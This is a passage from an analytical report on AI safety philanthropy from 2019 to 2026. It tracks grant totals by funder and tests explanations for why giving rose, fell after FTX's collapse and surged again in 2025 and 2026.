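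LTFF's managers also reconsidered their earlier grants and how much they paid researchers. Linchuan Zhang had recommended $200,000 for the founders of Manifold Markets in early 2022. In June 2023 he was still broadly glad of the grant, but wrote that the same sum was arguably "much more costly now" because there was less money for other projects. Habryka had been setting researchers' pay at about 30% below what they could earn in industry. After the collapse, he wondered whether the fund should pay much less and accept losing some talented people, so that more projects could survive the next sudden loss of funding.

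## Whether giving recovered, 2023 to 2026

AI safety giving fell well below its 2022 level in 2023, was probably still below it in 2024, and was far above it in 2025. The table extends the yearly count, in millions of dollars, using McAleese's totals from public grant lists for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | SFF | LTFF | Future Fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 72 | 6 | 5 | 32 | 115 |
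| 2023 | 46 | 30 | 4 | closed | 80 |
| 2024 | 64 | 13 | 4 | closed | 81 |

The three surviving funders gave a combined $83 million in 2022. Their total barely changed over the next two years, so they did not replace the Future Fund's $32 million.

Open Philanthropy's AI awards fell by 36% in 2023, while those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) rose sharply. Part of SFF's rise is due to the stricter list of recipients used for the 2022 figure. But its giving to all causes also more than doubled, from $18.1 million to $42.3 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that SFF listed with its own grants at Tallinn's request.

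SFF's total fell back to $24.0 million in 2024. That includes $4.1 million from a separate round for hardware that could verify or limit how people use AI chips. McAleese seems to have left this round out of the $81 million total for 2024, and adding it would raise that total to $85 million.

Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, cited McAleese's projection that the major funders would give about 30% less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. They doubted the figure because it seemed to underestimate Open Philanthropy's giving. The totals above show a fall of almost exactly 30%.

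In late 2023 the small funders were short of money, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) expected a gap of $450,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was short of staff, and Cotra was the only person there working mainly on technical AI safety grants. Skoglund and Jona counted five new grantmakers that year, but four of them planned to give at most $9.7 million in total, and some of that came from Tallinn under another name.

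### Staff before money

In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy wrote that its expansion in catastrophic risks that year was "more about staffing than funding". It had more than doubled its staff in two years, to about 110. Its assets had regained half of what they lost in 2022. It aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, but only if it found enough grants above the higher funding bar it had set after FTX failed.

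Open Philanthropy thought this was possible because the number of people working on these risks was growing. It estimated that fundable opportunities above its bar had increased by around 50% a year, though early evidence suggested that the growth might be slowing. At 50% a year, opportunities would grow 2.25-fold in two years, so a fixed budget that covered all of them at the start would cover only 44% at the end.

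Open Philanthropy gave no data for the estimate, which covered pandemics as well as AI. Favaloro, one of its own grantmakers, was less optimistic about technical AI safety. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back giving, but said that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

Open Philanthropy kept hiring in 2024 and grew to nearly 150 people, but it committed only about $50 million to technical AI safety that year. About half of that paid for better tests of what AI agents can do. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) called this rate of spending "too slow" in retrospect. A search for a senior specialist had failed, and disappointing results from earlier technical grants had made Open Philanthropy reluctant to spend more. Berger thought the organization had been slow to notice that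 more capable models were making safety research more productive. The low spending was therefore partly a choice, and more staff alone might not have changed it.

### Is the jump in 2025 real?

The two Coefficient Giving funds that cover AI and general work on catastrophic risks made about $400 million in grants in 2025, according to public records. That is more than six times the $64 million McAleese recorded for Open Philanthropy in 2024, but the totals are not directly comparable because McAleese included only grants labelled as AI, while the $400 million also includes community building, some of it for other risks.

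The public database had also become less complete. It generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. A reader of the spreadsheet *Historical EA funding data* suggested that the database might be missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The spreadsheet's 2024 and 2025 totals were then replaced with fuller ones, with a warning that they were no longer comparable with earlier years.

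Coefficient Giving's own totals avoid most of these problems. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, so its giving by this definition roughly doubled. The remaining threefold difference in the apparent sixfold jump comes from wider categories and grants missing from the earlier count.

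Technical safety funding grew fastest. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. If the larger totals include this money, funding for security and fieldbuilding rose about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

The next table extends the comparison back to 2022, in millions of dollars. It covers only Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving) and leaves out 2023 because no comparable totals are available.

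| What the total includes | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | unknown | 46 | 157 | unknown |
| AI safety and fieldbuilding | 145 | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| The same, plus biosecurity | about 195 | 198 | 416 | over 1,150 |

The $145 million for 2022 includes all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist community grants, so it is probably a little high for this comparison. The $195 million again assumes that longtermist work received 30% of that year's giving. On either definition, Open Philanthropy's giving grew little between 2022 and 2024. It reached its goal of doubling spending on catastrophic risks in 2025.

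Giving recovered in 2025 whichever definition is used. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million that year for technical safety alone, more than the $115 million that all four funders gave in 2022 for all AI safety work, including policy. Inflation of about 10% over those three years would raise the 2022 total to only $127 million.

It is less clear whether giving had already recovered in 2024. If fieldbuilding stayed at its 2022 level of $72.5 million, about $95 million of Coefficient Giving's $168 million went to AI safety itself. Adding SFF and LTFF brings the total to $113 million, which is much more than the $81 million in public records and almost equal to the 2022 total. However, the $113 million includes unpublished grants and other donors' money, which the 2022 count mostly omits, and it is about 8% below the 2022 total after inflation.

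### The surge in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion for the year. In March, Berger had warned in its letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use large sums later.

A few large grants account for much of this. The largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has approved so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

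These totals again count multi-year grants in full. If every grant lasted two years and grantees spent half each year, spending would still more than double, from about $260 million in 2025 to about $675 million in 2026.

AI also took a growing share of the money, which richer donors alone would not explain. It received about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024, including fieldbuilding, and about a third in 2025. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, which would put AI's share at about half.

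Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for the urgency. Its head of AI and biosecurity grants now expected transformative AI sooner, and it wanted grantees to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. Smith cited an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

Coefficient Giving also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides its investigator. A $10 million grant for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. Staff time was still the main limit on its work.

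### Other funders

By 2025, several other organisations were giving more than SFF had given in AI safety grants in 2022. The table shows estimates in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

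These estimates are too broad to add to the earlier totals. Longview Philanthropy estimated in 2025 that it had directed over $50 million that year, including money for work on nuclear weapons. Its private AI fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*.

The $350 million expected from Longview in 2026 is especially uncertain. Longview's published running total rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year, and the estimate doubles that increase. But Longview had already moved more than $55 million by October 2023, so its giving in 2025 should have taken the total past $89 million before 2026 began. Either the running total covers only some of Longview's work or the increase includes older grants.

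The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to spend at least $1 billion over a year on all its programmes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). The $250 million in the table is a guess at the share for its "AI resilience" programme. OpenAI says that programme covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so the amount for AI safety should be smaller.

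Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also supports animal welfare, and its planned $100 million may cover all its causes. The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) totalled $34.9 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Sorting the recipients by cause gives about $29 million for AI. The fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

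Governments and companies contributed too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs an alignment research programme with £27 million from public, philanthropic and company partners. Adding the full £27 million to the table could count some philanthropic money twice.

The field still depended on one funder. Open Philanthropy supplied 63% of the four-funder total in 2022, and Coefficient Giving supplied about 76% of the table's total in 2025. Its share would fall to 58% in 2026 if the other funders gave as much as expected.

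### The earlier trend

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a July 2022 analysis, gives a rough estimate of where giving was heading before FTX failed. It adjusted 107 grants for inflation and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by $9.3 million a year in 2020 dollars. For 2025, the analysis predicted about $96 million in 2020 dollars, or $105 million after adding 1.75% a year for inflation.

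The line fits loosely. It accounts for 42% of the variation in the yearly totals (R² = 0.42), and a few large grants could shift it. The p-value is 0.11, which means that if giving had no real trend, seven years of data would still produce a slope at least this far from zero about one time in nine. A 90% confidence interval for the slope runs from slightly below zero to about $19 million a year.

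The table extends the line with the analysis's own inflation rate and compares it with what Open Philanthropy gave, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Trend | Known AI grants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71 | 72 | +1 |
| 2023 | 82 | 46 | −36 |
| 2024 | 93 | 64 | −29 |
| 2025 | 105 | at least 157 | at least +52 |

The prediction for 2022 was almost exactly right, although the analysis appeared before the year ended. Open Philanthropy then gave $65 million less than the trend over 2023 and 2024 combined. In 2025, technical safety grants alone offset $52 million of that shortfall, and AI policy grants may have offset the rest. Prices rose faster than the analysis assumed, but correcting for this raises the 2025 prediction only to about $120 million.

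Forecasters also failed to predict the jump. When Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021) closed to new predictions in May 2025, the median forecast for that year was $75.5 million. The upper quartile was $119 million, well below what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety alone. The median had risen only slightly from $70.4 million in July 2022, despite nearly three years of AI progress.

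The setback lasted about two years when measured against the 2022 level or the straight line, but longer if the field's opportunities really grew by 50% a year. To keep pace with that growth, Open Philanthropy's $145 million for AI safety and fieldbuilding in 2022 would have had to rise to about $490 million in 2025 and $730 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025, so on this measure it did not catch up until 2026.

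Coefficient Giving argued in 2026 that money received that year was worth more than money received two years later, because organisations need time to hire and expand. By the same reasoning, a dollar that arrived in 2025 did less good than it would have done in 2023, so the later money could not fully make up for the delay.

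## Testing the explanations for the rise

Six causes could explain why AI safety giving grew between 2019 and 2022: scaling results, timeline reports, funders' essays, donors' wealth, a larger supply of good projects, and more people to assess them. All six increased over the same few years, so timing is weak evidence for any one of them. But each should have left other evidence.

| Cause | When giving should rise | What should grow | Who should receive the money |
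|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling results | After mid-2020, and again in 2023 | AI's share of each funder's giving | Groups working on large language models |
| Timeline reports | Around September 2020, or earlier inside Open Philanthropy | AI giving relative to biosecurity | Work that could pay off before the forecast date |
| Funders' essays | After July 2021 | Longtermist giving, and the number of donors | AI and other longtermist causes |
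| Donors' wealth | When share and cryptocurrency prices rise | All of a donor's causes | Mainly grantees that can expand easily |
| More good projects | After applications rise | Giving at an unchanged funding bar | New organisations |
| More grantmakers | After funders hire | The number of grants | Small or little-known applicants |

### AI and GiveWell

Open Philanthropy gave $100 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2020 and $300 million in 2021. These charities provide goods such as malaria nets and vitamin A supplements, so no result about language models explains the increase. The comparison is useful because the same two donors paid for the AI grants.

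| Year | Assets at the end of the year (2021 = 100) | GiveWell's charities | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | unknown | 100 | 14 to 44 |
| 2021 | 100 | 300 | 69 to 110 |
| 2022 | about 50 | 350 | 72 |
| 2023 | about 75 | 100 | 46 |

The lower AI figures for 2020 and 2021 are sums of known grants, and the upper figures are based on the cumulative total in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The GiveWell figure for 2023 is one year's share of a three-year, $300 million commitment.

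Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million across all causes in 2020, according to Karnofsky, and over $400 million in 2021. AI giving also rose in 2021, so greater wealth could have increased both. These totals put AI's share between 7% and 22% in 2020 and between 17% and 28% in 2021, so the share could have fallen slightly or quadrupled.

GiveWell's charities can't have received quite the whole increase, although subtracting their money from the rounded totals leaves about $100 million in each year. AI received at least $69 million in 2021, and Karnofsky and Berger reported $50 million in seed funding for a new criminal justice organisation. Together these exceed $100 million, without counting animal welfare, science or biosecurity.

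Wealth was also only part of the reason for the GiveWell increase. Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021) reported the increase alongside the fast growth of technology and cryptocurrency fortunes. Berger's *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (2021) gave four reasons, one of which was growth in the money that Open Philanthropy expected itself and like-minded donors to give. The others were that GiveWell had found many more good opportunities, that Open Philanthropy now valued saving lives more highly relative to raising incomes, and that a more thorough analysis of how these factors interact had led Open Philanthropy to lower its funding bar for GiveWell's charities by about 20%.

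In 2022, wealth and opportunities moved in opposite directions, which makes their effects easier to separate. By July, Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by about 40%, while GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of opportunities that met a fixed standard, up from the expected $430 million. Open Philanthropy had planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities that year. A 40% cut would have left $300 million, but it gave $350 million. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) attributed the cut to the fall in assets and its smaller size to GiveWell's progress. Wealth clearly affected how much Open Philanthropy gave to these charities.

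### Why wealth should affect AI less

Berger and Favaloro expected research grants to respond less to changes in wealth. In their example, a charity that distributes malaria nets produces 1,100 units of benefit per dollar with its first $10 million and 1,000 with its next $10 million, because it can move on to another area. A charity that researches malaria treatments produces 2,000 units per dollar at first but only 500 after that, because it can't find enough qualified researchers. If a funder becomes poorer and raises its bar from 950 units to 1,050, it stops paying for the second $10 million of nets but makes the same research grant as before.

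A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the value of the next dollar, v, falls as annual spending, S, rises:

v = k / S^a

Here k measures how good the opportunities are, and a measures how quickly they run out. A funder keeps spending until v falls to its bar, b, so it spends:

S = (k / b)^(1/a)

If a is 1, returns are logarithmic and doubling the bar halves spending. In *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, Berger and Oehlsen considered logarithmic returns a reasonable starting assumption for research and advocacy, but thought GiveWell's opportunities ran out more slowly. If a is 0.5, doubling the bar cuts spending by three-quarters.

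Between July 2022 and the 2023 decision, Open Philanthropy raised its global health bar from about 1,150 units to just over 2,000. Starting from $350 million, the model gives about $200 million a year if a = 1 and $116 million if a = 0.5. Open Philanthropy chose $100 million a year. The size of the cut is consistent with spending on this cause being very sensitive to the bar, although 0.5 is only an illustrative value and Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid cutting off a long-standing partner too suddenly.

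AI safety funding mostly pays for researchers and policy staff, so its value of a is probably closer to 1. Applying 2021's 20% cut in the bar to AI would then have raised AI giving by 25%. Even if AI received $44 million in 2020, the highest possible figure, a 25% rise would bring it to only $55 million, well short of the $69 million or more it received in 2021. This check is rough because Open Philanthropy had not published a bar for AI, but it suggests that wealth alone was not enough to explain the rise. The $38.9 million renewal of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) could account for the gap, and the renewal's timing depended on when the center needed more money.

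### Tallinn's pledge

The effect of wealth is easier to see in Tallinn's giving, because his pledge tied each year's minimum to the price of ether. The table shows amounts for all causes, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Minimum | Given | Given as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2.2 | 4.3 | about 2.0 |
| 2021 | 14.4 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 2022 | 19.9 | 23 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 23.8 | 44 | 1.8 |
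| 2024 | 42 | 51 | 1.2 |

The minimum Tallinn had pledged to give in 2020 is an estimate, because *jaan tallinn's 2020 philanthropy overview* reports only that he gave about twice that amount. In 2021 the minimum rose more than sixfold, and he gave five times as much as the year before. His wealth and his pledge are enough to explain that increase.

The division of grants among causes also fits this explanation. If GPT-3 had caused the increase, AI should have received a larger share. AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants instead fell from 35% in 2020 to 26% in 2021 by the strict count of AI recipients, or to 32% if the Center on Long-Term Risk is counted as an AI group. Tallinn has also said that the volume of his philanthropy is correlated with his net worth.

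The pledge also explains why Tallinn's giving did not fall with the cryptocurrency market in 2022. Ether dropped from about $3,700 at the end of 2021 to a low of $993.64, but that was still above the lowest price of 2021, so his pledged minimum rose. *jaan tallinn's 2022 philanthropy overview* reports that he gave slightly more than the year before.

### What happened in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If evidence of progress in AI led directly to larger budgets, they should have grown rapidly in 2023. Instead, Open Philanthropy's AI awards fell by 36% that year, and the combined total for the three surviving funders barely changed from 2022.

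Wealth doesn't explain the timing at Open Philanthropy very well either. Its assets roughly halved in 2022, while its AI awards held steady, and partly recovered in 2023, while those awards fell. A delay between changes in wealth and changes in grants would explain this, since many of the 2022 grants were probably under way before share prices reached their low. The collapse of FTX also led Open Philanthropy to pause most new longtermist commitments and then to adopt a higher bar for funding.

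The 2023 figures are stronger evidence against public attention as a cause than against scaling results. Open Philanthropy wrote that the degree of public interest had surprised it but the underlying developments had not. A funder that already expects rapid progress has little reason to change its budget when that progress arrives.

AI progress also seems to have affected Open Philanthropy's plans before it affected its grants. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the fall in assets, growth in opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks and "events in the world" had prompted a review of how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy named the surge of interest in AI as one of the big changes behind the review. It then cut its support for GiveWell to $100 million a year and set a goal of roughly doubling its spending on catastrophic risks. Its explanation of the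 review is the clearest statement from a major funder that developments in AI influenced a budget, but the review began only at the end of 2022, so it can't explain the earlier rise.

Tallinn is the main exception. According to *jaan tallinn's 2023 philanthropy overview*, he made $44 million in grants that year, almost twice as much as in 2022, although the minimum he had promised rose by only 20%. Ether was also worth less throughout 2023 than at the end of 2021. New evidence about AI could explain the extra giving, and so could the loss of the Future Fund, which left good projects looking for another donor.

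Few new donors appeared, and none of the four main funders entered the field because of Karnofsky's 2021 essays. The essays are unlikely to have converted many large donors, since even ChatGPT seems to have converted few. In 2026, *AI safety funder bulletin* noted that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors.

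### What Open Philanthropy said limited its giving

Open Philanthropy's most direct explanation for its growth was the supply of projects. Berger wrote that longtermist spending had been "limited mostly by the size and number of opportunities for productive grantmaking". He said longtermist areas had since matured enough to use more money, which prompted the growth in spending in 2022.

This statement also weakens several of the other explanations. If Open Philanthropy already had more money for AI than it could spend well, becoming richer would not have made much difference, and neither would a report or essay arguing that AI deserved a larger share.

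Forecasts could have influenced the budget through Cotra's work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ajeya Cotra*, she had also estimated the returns to funding different catastrophic risks and studied how to divide the budget among "worldviews", such as longtermism, that rest on different moral assumptions. But Open Philanthropy did not decide to revisit the split until the autumn of 2022, two years after her timelines report and a year after Karnofsky's essays. According to Berger, the fall in assets had made the tradeoffs "much more direct".

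The list of recipients supports Berger's account for 2022 but not for 2021. In 2021, about 85% of the known AI money went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and CSET, which Open Philanthropy already funded. In 2022, at least 42% went to Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the deep learning projects, none of which appear among Open Philanthropy's known AI grants from 2019 and 2020. Some of the professors in the deep learning group may have received earlier grants under other headings.

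CSET's large renewal hides some of this growth. Excluding CSET, Open Philanthropy awarded between $22 million and $63 million for AI in 2021, compared with $72 million in 2022. Its giving to the rest of the field therefore rose by between 15% and 220%, even though the overall total may have fallen.

A shortage of good projects and a shortage of money are partly linked, because a richer funder can set a lower bar. For example, Open Philanthropy made a grant for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, and later explained that FTX's huge commitments had made resources seem more abundant and lowered its bar. After FTX failed, the grant no longer met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the building. This was a community grant rather than an AI grant, but the same people set the bar for both.

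Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, also described a shortage of projects. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for some kinds of work on AI risk, but that years of searching had turned up only a few opportunities that met the bar for funding.

### How many people were making grants

In her August 2022 update on AI timelines, Cotra had said that a lack of staff time was holding back Open Philanthropy's AI spending. She and Berger may have been describing the same problem, since projects count as opportunities only if someone finds and assesses them.

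Open Philanthropy had very few specialists in technical AI safety. In a 2023 forum discussion, Cotra wrote that she had begun making grants in November 2022 and was the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on technical research. A reader asked whether this meant the organization had almost no full-time technical grantmakers before then. Another reader replied that Daniel Dewey had been a program officer for AI risk for several years but had left before May 2021.

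If nobody replaced Dewey, the position was empty for at least 18 months. During that time, Open Philanthropy awarded $14.5 million for deep learning projects and $10.7 million to Redwood Research. Staff with other responsibilities must have done the work. Asya Bergal, for example, helped write the call for deep learning projects and also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Technical grants grew while the number of specialists apparently shrank, so hiring more specialists can't have caused the increase. Putting most of the money into a few very large grants would have saved staff time.

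The shortage of staff is a better explanation for what happened in 2023. Cotra spent her first few months assessing applicants who had lost funding from FTX, many of them academics. Renewals and referrals then took up much of her time, and she held off on open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications. Open Philanthropy later advertised more than 20 jobs in catastrophic risk reduction, including several on Cotra's team, which she described in *New roles on my team*. It eventually concluded that it had hired too slowly for this work.

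Other funders found ways to add grantmakers without hiring them. At the Future Fund, regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI awards up to June 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's usual process could not handle all the money Tallinn might owe, so in January 2022 it introduced Speculation Grants, which gave selected people their own budgets. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, received $200,000 to distribute. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) invited readers to apply and hoped that his post would attract applications that other funders in the programme could support too.

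An LTFF manager recalled in 2023 that some combination of staff capacity and the supply of good applications had historically limited the fund's grantmaking, but that this had become much less true. Yet the fund had already described a funding gap in its May 2021 report. Both accounts could be true if the fund ran short of money in some rounds and of managers' time in others.

### The indirect effect of scaling results

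Scaling results could have increased giving without directly changing any funder's mind. Researchers may have moved into AI safety or started new organisations because of GPT-3, then applied for grants. Funders would have seen more good projects and increased their budgets. If asked why, they would have cited the projects rather than GPT-3, as Berger did.

Some recipients fit this explanation. In the first round of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $582,000 from Tallinn for the Language Model Safety Fund and $1,274,000 for Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy also paid for research on how language models misbehave. Large language models gave researchers something new to study, but that doesn't prove more people entered the field. The same people might otherwise have asked for money to study a different kind of AI.

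Funders had also been creating future applicants through fellowships, courses and student groups. Open Philanthropy attributed the increase in good opportunities to the growing community of people working on catastrophic risks, and it had spent heavily on building that community. Some of the new projects in 2022 could therefore have resulted from grants made several years earlier.

The order of events would help to separate GPT-3's direct effect on funders from its indirect effect through researchers. If funders responded directly, they should have raised their AI budgets or lowered their standards before applications increased, and existing grantees should have received more money for similar plans. If the effect came through researchers, applications should have risen first, and new applicants should account for most of the growth, with funders' standards unchanged.

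Testing these explanations would require dated scores for all applications, including rejected ones, along with internal budget decisions and founders' accounts of why they started. The available application counts are not enough. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund tripled soon after GPT-3's release, but the fund's managers mostly credited better outreach. Applications then doubled between late 2021 and 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was also making grants seem easier to get.

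Biosecurity is a poor comparison for testing whether scaling results explain the rise, because Covid-19 gave people a separate reason to take up biosecurity in 2020, just as GPT-3 appeared. Without the pandemic, it would have been a good comparison, since Open Philanthropy funded it from the same longtermist budget and GPT-3 gave nobody a new reason to work on it. If applications had then grown equally fast in both fields, scaling results would have been a poor explanation.

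### Grades

The grades below rate each explanation for the growth in AI safety budgets from 2019 to 2022. "Supported" means the timing fits the explanation, and either the recipients or the funder's own account fit it too. "Possible" means the evidence fits, but other causes explain it equally well. "Weak" means the evidence is missing or contradicts the explanation.

| Explanation | Overall | Open Philanthropy | Tallinn and SFF | Future Fund |
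|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling results, directly | Weak | Weak | Weak | Possible |
| Scaling results, through new projects | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Timeline reports | Weak | Weak | Weak | Possible |
| Funders' essays | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Donors' wealth | Supported | Possible | Supported | Supported |
| More good projects | Supported | Supported | Possible | Possible |
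| More grantmakers | Possible | Weak | Possible | Supported |

Wealth gets a high overall grade because of the Future Fund and SFF. When each grant is counted in full in the year it was awarded, these two funders account for about $38 million of the $58 million increase in the four funders' total. The Future Fund could not have existed without Bankman-Fried's apparent fortune, and it closed within days of losing that money. Wealth does not explain why the fund chose AI as one of its causes. Open Philanthropy's timeline reports rate as a possible explanation for that choice because Beckstead relied on them for his own forecasts.

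The reports and scaling results would rate higher as explanations of which projects received money than of why budgets rose. Open Philanthropy's call for deep learning projects is one example of their influence.
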